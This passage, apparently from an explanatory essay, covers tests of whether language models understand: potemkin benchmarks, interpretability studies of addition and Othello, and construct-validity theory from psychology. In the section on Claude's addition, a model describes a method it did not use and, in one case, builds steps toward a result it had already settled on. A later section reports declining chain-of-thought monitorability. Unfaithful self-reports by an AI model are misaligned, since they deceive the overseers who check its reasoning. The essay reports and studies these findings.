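A second automatic test began with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model got one right, it had to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them and grade its own answers. It also had to write and grade slightly wrong answers, to catch models that approve everything. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time, giving a doubled rate of 0.62. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkins, because a disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong.

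That argument doesn't cover cases where a model tries to introduce an error into a correct answer and fails. The answer is still correct, so a grader that approves it is right. The test counts this as a potemkin, although the model's only mistake was failing to introduce an error as instructed. This may help explain why o3-mini, which hardly ever contradicted itself in the first test, had a rate of 0.66 in this one. The models in both tests are from early 2025 or before, so the rates can't be applied to the models of late 2026.

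### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network's predictions resemble Johannes Kepler's account of planetary orbits or Isaac Newton's. Kepler described the orbits in 1609, almost eighty years before Newton explained them. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be, but Newton's law also applies to comets, tides and falling apples.

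In one test, researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the two masses and to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them, so a planet twice as far away feels a quarter of the pull. If the network's predictions had been based on something like this law, it should have needed only a few examples to work out the forces in new cases.

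The network predicted orbits well but got the forces badly wrong. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that matched its force predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different set of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits but didn't carry over to the closely related task of predicting forces.

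This is stronger evidence than a wrong answer to a trick question, because the researchers knew exactly what data the network was trained on and which law had produced it. Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found the underlying law. However, this network was trained only on orbits, and nothing in its training rewarded a formula that also covers forces. Newton knew about falling objects and the Moon, and was looking for one explanation of both. Training a model on a wider range of problems would do more to reward learning what they have in common.

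### Could a model trained on old texts discover relativity?

Newton's law appears many times in the training data of large language models, so a model's ability to state or apply it proves little about whether the model could have discovered it. A model trained only on texts from before a discovery couldn't recall the answer. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed training a model only on what was known in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

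The date makes the test hard but not impossible. By 1911 mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had published a calculation of how much gravity bends light, though his figure was about half the value given by general relativity. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's law predicts. A model could therefore check a new theory against that measured shift, much as a mathematician can check a proof with Lean.

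Success would be excellent evidence of understanding in the sense of Hills's list, because the model would have to draw conclusions that nobody had yet drawn. But almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find the theory, so researchers could learn very little from a model's failure. Testing models on a series of smaller discoveries from different years would be more informative, because models could make some and miss others, and researchers could compare their results with those of people who worked on the same problems at the time.

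Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern preface, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. The people running the test also know the answer, so a helpful question about curved space could give away the main idea.

There is also much less old text than modern text. Ranke-4B, a group of small history models announced in December 2025, includes one trained only on text from 1913 or earlier. It was trained on about 80 billion tokens, little more than 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If such a model failed to discover relativity, the most likely reason would be that it had too little training to do physics at all. Developers could generate more training material, such as physics exercises, but exercises written by a modern model might include information about relativity.

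## Looking for understanding inside the model, 2020 to 2026

A model's answers don't show how it produced them, whether it learned from modern text or only from books printed before 1913. Researchers can also examine the network itself, and a dispute that began in 2020 over whether text alone can teach meaning gave them a good reason to.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, however well it predicts the next word. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs of an expression *e* and a communicative intent *i*, which is what a speaker uses the expression to achieve. Understanding "Open the window!" means recovering the speaker's intent from the words, and that intent concerns a window, which is not part of language. They conclude that a system can't learn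 the relation from training text, because the text contains only the expressions.

In their illustration, two people are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets away with "Cool idea, great job!" because she supplies the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did. But then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are. (Bender and Koller put her plea to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!")

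The story strongly supports the conclusion that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that the octopus would give bad advice, because that depends on how much it has overheard. Two islanders' gossip contains little about bears, but a modern pretraining set contains survival guides, and current models give sensible advice for emergencies like a bear attack. Many of these models also learn from images, so they no longer fit Bender and Koller's description of a system trained only on text. The prediction that a lack of meaning would eventually show in conversation has held up badly, but the claim that the octopus doesn't know what its words are about doesn't depend on that prediction.

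In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a word's meaning is mainly its *conceptual role*, its relations to other concepts. A link to objects is only one part of that role, and some concepts lack it. "Justice" has no object to point to, and people can think about perpetual motion machines, which can't exist. For them, the meaning of "postage stamp" depends mainly on its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Nobody has considered every possible stamp, but people would recognise one that was made of glass, larger than a house or only online if someone paid for it to have a letter delivered.

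A model could learn conceptual roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which gravity causes. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law suggests that such an inference may fail, and Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it always succeeds. They argue that researchers can't tell which meanings a model has from its training data or design, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

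Philosophers have objected that the standard for a conceptual role should be higher. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual-role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inferences, so it isn't enough for a model to place similar words close together. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and", whose role a few rules of logic can specify, has no meaning when a model prints it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a different defence of the models, by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's text may inherit the reference in a similar way.

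Mitchell and Krakauer, in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), cite a survey of 480 language researchers in which 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), which presents the survey, explains that its organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined. Respondents may therefore have disagreed about what the word means as much as about the models.

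Mitchell and Krakauer asked whether models form anything like the rich mental models on which human understanding depends, and whether larger models form better concepts. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) compared how models internally arrange a vocabulary of 20,000 words with the human arrangement in a knowledge graph. Larger and better models matched the human arrangement more closely. However, this resemblance doesn't show that a model uses the arrangement to produce its answers. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change.

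### A network that adds by turning circles

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, step by step, what a trained network computes. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) survey the field's results and ask what they imply about understanding. One of their main examples is a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues.

Nanda's team trained a very small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The clock had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 gave 126 − 113 = 13. The team trained the network on only some of the possible sums, with their answers, and didn't give it the rule. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others, a sign that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per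 cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*.

Nanda's team analysed the network's parameters and found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. Each step on the clock is 360/113, or about 3.2 degrees. The number 55 becomes a turn of 175.2 degrees, and 71 becomes a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is the same position as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn returns to the same position.

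To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, which is 1 for a perfect match. On one circle, the correct answer and its neighbours get almost the same score, because the cosine is nearly flat near its peak. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. The table shows this for two circles, one turning 40 times as fast as the other.

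| Candidate answer to 55 + 71 | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.391 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.579 |

On the slow circle, 14 scores almost as well as 13, and on the fast one, 30 does, but only 13 scores well on both. The actual network combined five speeds.

Nanda's team checked this account by switching off parts of the network at different stages of training. Removing the parts that handle the rotations left the network to rely on memorised sums, while removing everything else left it to rely on rotations. The rotation mechanism formed before accuracy on unseen sums peaked. Accuracy jumped later, as a training penalty on large parameters cleared away the memorised answers, so for a while the network had a general method that did not show in its test scores.

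This is a good example of understanding as Wilkenfeld defines it, because a compact procedure replaced a long table. The network does less well on Hills's list of abilities. It can handle any two numbers on its clock, but the 113 positions are built into its parameters. A person who understood clock arithmetic could switch to a clock with 114 positions, whereas this network would need new training. It also learned the general method only when training penalised memorising.

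### A board reconstructed from moves

A second experiment, which Kenneth Li and colleagues first reported in 2022, comes closer to the octopus's situation. They trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C5". The network learned to predict legal next moves without ever being given a board or the rules.

In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Li's team withheld from training every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still predicted legal moves in those games, so it can't have been looking up stored games.

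To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used *probes*. A probe is a small separate model that receives the network's internal activity and learns to predict one fact from it, such as whether square D6 is empty, black or white. The simplest kind multiplies each activity value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. These simple probes failed at first. More complicated ones got as few as 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, but a complicated probe might be working out the board from traces of the moves, even if the network had not done so.

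Nanda and colleagues removed most of this doubt in 2023. They had simple probes predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and the probes classified almost every square correctly.

Both teams also tested whether the network used this internal board. They altered its record of a disc, for example by flipping the colour, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, which shows that it used the internal board to choose moves and that the board was not just a by-product of the calculation.

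The result counts strongly against the idea that patterns in text carry no information about the situation behind them. The network had access only to form, and it reconstructed the state of the game. Bender and Koller could still reply that it can't connect its internal board with wooden discs or a player's wish to win. The experiment also covers only a closed world of 64 squares. Even there, Beckmann and Queloz point out that the network used its internal board less consistently towards the end of a game, when simpler rules may have been enough. Later researchers found many special-purpose rules in the network, including one that updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

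### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied similar methods to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in such a model is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that imitates part of the model using 30 million *features*, each of which is rarely active and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. They then suppressed or swapped those features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as predicted.

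Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento", so the answer depended on an intermediate step that identified the state, and not only on a memorised pairing of Dallas with Austin. A shortcut operated alongside that step.

The model adds 36 and 59 along several paths at once. Some estimate the sum at about 92. Another computes the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

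Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The model used the feature in the citation without being asked to add, which is better evidence of a general skill than a correct sum would be.

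When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That was not the method they had observed inside it. This is probably because the model learned to add by predicting text that contains sums, and separately learned to explain addition by predicting text in which people explain it.

The explanation correctly shows why 36 + 59 is 95, but it misdescribes how the model reached the answer. A rater or an AI judge would rightly give it full marks, but those marks would not measure the process that produced the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which summarises the same research, describes a more troubling case in which the model first settled on the result a calculation should have and then found steps that led to it. Steps written this way give no independent support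 to the answer.

A false account of one's own method doesn't prove a lack of understanding. People can recognise a face or balance on a bicycle without being able to say how. But explaining is one of the abilities in Hills's account, and the example shows that a model can explain a method without using it. To find out whether the method the model does use would work on harder sums, an examiner has to set harder sums or inspect the model's internal computation.

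These findings come from selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute network also copies the original imperfectly. The experiments on the original model partly address these weaknesses, since researchers would have been unlikely to predict "Sacramento" from a wrong account of the Texas step.

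### Three tiers and a motley mix

Beckmann and Queloz start from the view that understanding means grasping connections, and arrange the evidence in three tiers.

| Tier | What the model connects | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them | Links between features, which may change as events unfold | The Othello board |
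| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit | Addition by rotation |

Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present in the input. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

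Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models can no longer be seen as mere counters of word sequences. But they also find that models run many mechanisms in parallel, from stored passages and crude shortcuts to general procedures. They call this a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary enormously in expertise and rarely consult one another. Other mechanisms can outweigh a sound one. For example, models contain a circuit that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if its premises are absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the content of the premises.

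Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose work Beckmann and Queloz also describe, separated some of the mechanisms inside a model by measuring how much its average error grows when each part of its parameters changes slightly. Changing parts that the model uses for many inputs raises the average error a lot, while changing parts it uses for only a few inputs hardly affects it. When the researchers removed the rarely used parts, the model largely lost the ability to recite passages and answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. This separates recall from reasoning more directly than any test from outside the model could. Wide use doesn't prove understanding, though, because a crude shortcut may also apply to many inputs.

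The evidence for the three tiers is uneven. Researchers have found millions of features for concepts in large commercial models, but the clearest case of a discovered principle comes from a network that could only do addition modulo one fixed number. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles a model learned in training from principles it works out when given a new kind of problem, and the circuits they discuss are evidence only of the former.

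### Narrow rules and disordered insides

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues drew a more sceptical conclusion from how language models do arithmetic. They found that the models use a large collection of narrow rules rather than one general algorithm or a memorised table. One rule might respond when the sum falls within a certain range, and another when it is even. Each rule raises the probability of some answers, and the right answer is usually the one whose probability most of them raise.

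Narrow rules can still add up to a sound method. If an estimate is off by less than five, the last digit determines the sum exactly, so Claude's method of combining the two for 36 + 59 is as valid as carrying. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but for two ten-digit numbers, estimating the sum to within five is nearly as hard as computing it exactly. Nikankin's finding concerns sums that a model answers at once, whereas a model that writes out its working can carry digits on the page.

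A more general worry is that two networks can give identical outputs even when one is far more disordered inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. In each pair, one network had evolved on a website where visitors repeatedly picked images they liked and bred new ones from them, and the other had learned the finished picture by ordinary training. Changing a single parameter in the evolved network could alter the skull in a meaningful way, such as opening its mouth. Similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture. Kumar's team suggest that large models may be disordered in the same way, which would make it harder for them to build on what they know.

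The comparison proves that a network can produce a perfect output without being orderly inside. That this also applies to language models is a hypothesis, since each of these networks had only one picture to learn and nothing rewarded it for drawing a skull with an open mouth, whereas language models have to handle many variations on the same material. The Othello board and the reused addition feature show that language models can develop orderly parts, but not how much of a large model is orderly.

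### Hard problems without written steps

Models once had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gave researchers an easier source of evidence about their methods, but this is changing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks how easily people can oversee new models. Its December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

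One test asked models to solve mathematics problems without any written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested earlier was problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without written steps. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability.

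The presence or absence of written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than before. A model that gives only an answer to a hard problem may have done a long internal calculation, so the lack of working no longer suggests a guess. When there is a page of working, the model may have been able to answer without it, and the working may leave out what decided the answer. A complete proof is an exception because readers can check its validity without knowing how the model found it.

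This makes internal evidence more valuable just as it becomes harder to get. The circuits described above come from toy networks or from models released by the end of 2024, and most of them explain a single number, word or move. They give little idea of how GPT-6 Astra does 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out the steps.

### What a look inside can settle

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Pavlick argued in 2023 that whether models have the structure needed for meaning is an empirical question. That is clearly right for many narrower questions. Experiments have established that Claude's answer about Dallas depended on an internal representation of Texas, and that the Othello network uses an internal representation of the board. They did this by changing the suspected cause, which asking the model more questions could not have done. Finding a mechanism proves that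 it operates in the cases tested, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it is absent when the tools work on only a quarter of prompts.

Whether such a mechanism amounts to understanding depends on what the word means. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, so by their definition no internal structure in a network trained only on text can be enough. *Language writ large* similarly holds that models lack the contact through senses and movement that connects people's words to things. Searle would not accept a better description of the rules as evidence of understanding either. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning depends on the relations between internal states, so by their account the evidence bears on meaning directly. By Hills's list, internal evidence is useful only for predicting which new questions a model will answer correctly.

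Beckmann and Queloz define understanding as grasping connections. This definition has wide support among philosophers, but it is also one that features and circuits can satisfy. They think mature human understanding also includes striving to explain as much as possible with as few principles as possible, and they find no such striving in models. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) go further in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, blaming human metaphors for the stalemate over whether models have "genuine understanding" or only do "pattern matching". They suggest that models build their own form of understanding from text, and that researchers should study its logic instead of listing its human-like traits.

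A person who wants to rely on a model can often leave "understanding" undefined. In the freezing lake example, they need to know whether a correct explanation came from recall or from a mechanism that relates density to temperature and salt. An experiment could in principle distinguish the two by altering the model's internal representation of the water's density and checking whether its prediction of where the water freezes changes accordingly.

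## Why understanding resists direct measurement

### Testing for something nobody can see

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, but clinics and schools still want to test for them. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what evidence a test needs before publication. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), developed the idea that most later theories build on.

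Cronbach and Meehl called a quality like understanding a *construct*, an attribute that psychologists postulate and expect to affect how people do on a test. A researcher can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, because taking dictation is itself spelling. No single measure can serve as that kind of check for a construct, so the researcher has to compare the test with many other measures, using a theory that predicts how each should relate to it. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of predicted relations a *nomological network*, from the Greek word for law.

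In their example, scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The questionnaire may measure proneness to anxiety, or it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Three more correlations suggest anxiety: 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much worse a student thinks under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. The scores have almost no relation to career aims or social class, which is hard to explain if the questionnaire measures ambition.

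*Convergent validity* means that a test agrees with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* means that it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different constructs. Suppose researchers give many models two new tests of how well they understand physics. The correlations in the table are made up.

| Other measure | Expected correlation | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
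| Predicting what happens when one condition changes | high | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Finding the flaw in a bad explanation | high | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Reciting textbook facts | moderate | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Average length of answers | near zero | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Test A fits the expected pattern. The rows after the first two suggest that Test B mostly measures recall and wordiness, but a researcher who looked only at the first two rows might accept it as well, because its correlations there are positive.

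Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score is relevant, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, and for the example they define creativity as independent of knowledge. If the test has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of the variation in its scores is unrelated to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires invention suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36 per cent, so its share would be between 36 and 84 per cent.

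The same arithmetic applies to the WebGPT reward model in Singhal's experiments, whose scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. If length is irrelevant to quality, at least 52 per cent of the variation in those scores is also irrelevant to quality. That minimum doesn't hold if good answers sometimes have to be longer, and the correlation can't establish whether they do.

Validation can persuade only people who accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl describe one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks on others and another who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence may convince the second that a test is good and the first that it is bad. Similarly, a strong correlation between a test of understanding and skill at altered problems would impress someone who accepts Hills's list of abilities, but it would not persuade Searle, who thinks a machine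 could pass any such test without understanding anything.

### From a score to a claim

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service argues that validity belongs to the meaning of a score rather than to the test. The same score may support one conclusion but not another.

Messick describes two main threats to validity. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as a test of understanding would if it asked only for definitions. It may also measure something outside the construct. A history test with difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are too low. A sight-reading test gives scores that are too high to musicians who have already practised the piece, as a benchmark does to a model trained on its questions.

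People can disagree about which skills a test should measure. Skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers made it part of a broader quality they call "mathematical power". People could disagree in the same way about a model that proves theorems but explains them badly.

Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this view into a procedure. Whoever wants to use a score writes out the steps from the answers to the final claim and the assumptions behind each step, then looks for evidence on each assumption. For example, if a model gets 95 per cent on a set of school word problems, someone might infer that it would do about as well on other problems of the same kind, then that it is good at school mathematics in general, and finally that it can reason. Evidence that it would do as well on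 similar problems does little to support the claim that it can reason.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this procedure to machine learning. For the first step, it is enough that the test questions are independent of the model, drawn at random from one population, and sufficiently numerous. Later steps need further assumptions about how the questions relate to the wider ability.

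Interpreting a low score also requires an argument. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used data on thousands of families to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did badly. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that anyone who concludes from this that life outcomes are unpredictable, as some people did, must first rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information. Apple's researchers likewise needed to rule out other explanations before they counted failures on unsolvable river puzzles as failures of reasoning.

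### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well published benchmarks for language models meet such standards. They filtered 46,114 papers from leading conferences by keyword, then with GPT-4o mini, and finally by hand, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that remained.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
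| Defined the quality they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (share of those with one) | 47.8% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly every paper had a weakness. Researchers can use a contested definition of reasoning, since they can't wait for everyone to agree on one, but readers need to know which definition they chose. Omitting statistics is harder to excuse, as the dispute over GSM-Symbolic showed.

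At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied partly on questions chosen because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a score on its problems wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

The researchers also examined GSM8K and judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics, though leaked questions had probably raised scores over time. They were more doubtful that its scores measure "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and nobody had separated the two.

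The review's percentages are approximate, because when a second expert repeated the review of 46 papers, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

### Abilities behind the scores

Checking convergent and discriminant validity requires scores from many models on many tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025; master's thesis, Oxford) used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them.

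Language models pose a difficulty that human test-takers don't, because bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything and two tests may agree only because both reflect size. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with size and they share nothing else, their correlation with each other will still be 0.64, which happens to be the average Kearns found between tasks. After he removed the effect of the number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement but not most. The rest may come from shared abilities or from something else Kearns didn't measure, such as better training data.

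Kearns then estimated five underlying abilities from the scores. With the usual method, one ability explained 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared, and other researchers had interpreted a similar result as general intelligence. With his own method, which takes account of model size, Kearns found three substantial abilities, with shares of 41, 36 and 14 per cent. He concluded that the single dominant ability largely reflected model size.

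His results don't support that explanation very well. The new method also rescales the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the top. With the rescaling but no information about size, the shares were 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant ability.

Kearns also tested whether his estimates could predict scores on a task he had left out. They had a lower average error than the main rival method and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance. The thesis shows how researchers can look for abilities behind benchmark scores, but it doesn't establish that they have found the right ones.

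### Does the ability have to exist?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends that researchers return to Cronbach and Meehl's approach. Before writing a benchmark for reasoning, researchers would draw up a network specifying which tasks reasoning includes and how it should relate to other abilities. Freiesleben starts from human psychology, where reasoning is associated with working memory but should be largely independent of emotional intelligence. If the models' scores fit the network, researchers may say the benchmark measures reasoning as defined in the network.

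The main rival theory is much stricter. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. An anxiety test measures nothing if anxiety does not exist, however well its scores fit a network of correlations.

Freiesleben objects that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Research on models' internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding two numbers. He also thinks Messick and Kane say too little about what a construct is, although he and Zezulka adopt Kane's approach in their paper and treat the two kinds of theory as complementary.

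There is some evidence against borrowing a network from human psychology. Kearns describes how Ilić and Gignac had earlier tried to sort leaderboard tasks by the human theory that Freiesleben suggests, but couldn't get an acceptable fit with 591 models. Freiesleben allows that the network may need revision for machines, but says that researchers should often doubt the benchmarks first. That is reasonable while benchmarks are as weak as Bean and colleagues found, but if researchers always blame the benchmark, no result can count against the theory.

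Which side is right matters a good deal for measuring understanding. Block's stored-reply machine would pass every written test in any network, so correlations between such tests could never reveal that it doesn't understand. Borsboom's theory could rule out the machine's understanding, but only if someone looked inside it. The analysis of the small neural network that learned clock arithmetic shows the kind of evidence this stricter standard requires, but researchers have no comparable analysis of a large model's grasp of physics.

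### A few questions about unlimited cases

Researchers give several reasons why understanding is particularly hard to test. One is that it covers an unlimited number of cases. Someone who understands why lakes freeze from the top can answer countless questions that no examiner has thought of.

A random sample of questions can give a good estimate of a model's success rate, even if there are infinitely many possible questions. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly, its success rate on all such questions is very probably between 88 and 92 per cent. If it answers 300 out of 300 correctly, its error rate is very probably below 1 per cent. No sample can prove that a model never makes mistakes, but nobody requires such proof for people either.

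Choosing the questions at random is much harder. There is no list of all the situations where an understanding of lakes applies, and question writers often overlook the most revealing ones. Teachers manage with a few questions because they know the mistakes pupils tend to make, which is the idea behind Mancoridis's keystones.

Researchers know less about how models go wrong than about how people do, but they can test a model on a million questions, so mapping its typical errors is mainly a matter of cost. However many questions they ask, though, success on the kinds of cases they have tried doesn't guarantee success on a new kind. The same limit applies to people and to every scientific theory.

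### Judges who know less than the author

A judge may know less than whoever wrote the answer. After one kind of training, Wen's raters misjudged 58.5 per cent of the arguments. Adding more raters wouldn't necessarily help, because majority voting improves accuracy only when raters are usually right. If each rater independently had a 58.5 per cent chance of being wrong on every question, a majority of 25 raters would be right only about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent for a single rater.

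People can often check work they couldn't have produced. A program can verify a proof that no living mathematician could have written, and a doctoral examiner usually knows less about the thesis topic than the candidate does. The examiner can ask questions, consult the sources and spend a week on the thesis. The raters in Wen's study had three minutes and couldn't ask questions. Lifting such limits mostly requires more money or time.

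Cronbach and Meehl add a more hopeful argument, that a good measure can start from poor judgments. They grant that a human judgment used to check a test may be no better than the test. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. But people first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. They came to trust it more than their hands because its readings were steadier and fitted simple laws about melting points and gas pressure.

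Understanding could become measurable in a similar way, though nobody has yet found laws for it as simple as those for gases. Until then, measuring it is difficult mostly because of the work involved. The difficulty becomes one of principle when no one can check an answer by any means, such as a judgment about a distant future that depends on events nobody can foresee.

### Published tests

A published test can enter a model's training data, and Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even when developers act in good faith. Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition then fails, and the score no longer estimates how the model would do on new questions. Even if the questions never leak, researchers who keep choosing whichever training methods do best on one benchmark gradually end up with methods that suit that benchmark.

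The psychologist Harold Gulliksen suggested that a test still measures something worthwhile if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their marks, but is a poor measure if only the marks improve. The equivalent check for a model is to train it on one set of problems and then test it on work that needs the same understanding but looks different.

Test writers can keep questions private, replace them regularly or have a program generate new ones. These measures are feasible but take continuing work, and more of it for understanding than for arithmetic. A program can generate new sums indefinitely, but testing understanding requires questions that hardly anyone has written about, and people soon write about a question once it appears online.

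### One answer, different processes

A model may give the same right answer by remembering it, using a shortcut or working it out. More questions make some of these explanations unlikely, but any finite set of answers fits more than one process, so no test based only on answers can establish for certain which one the model used.

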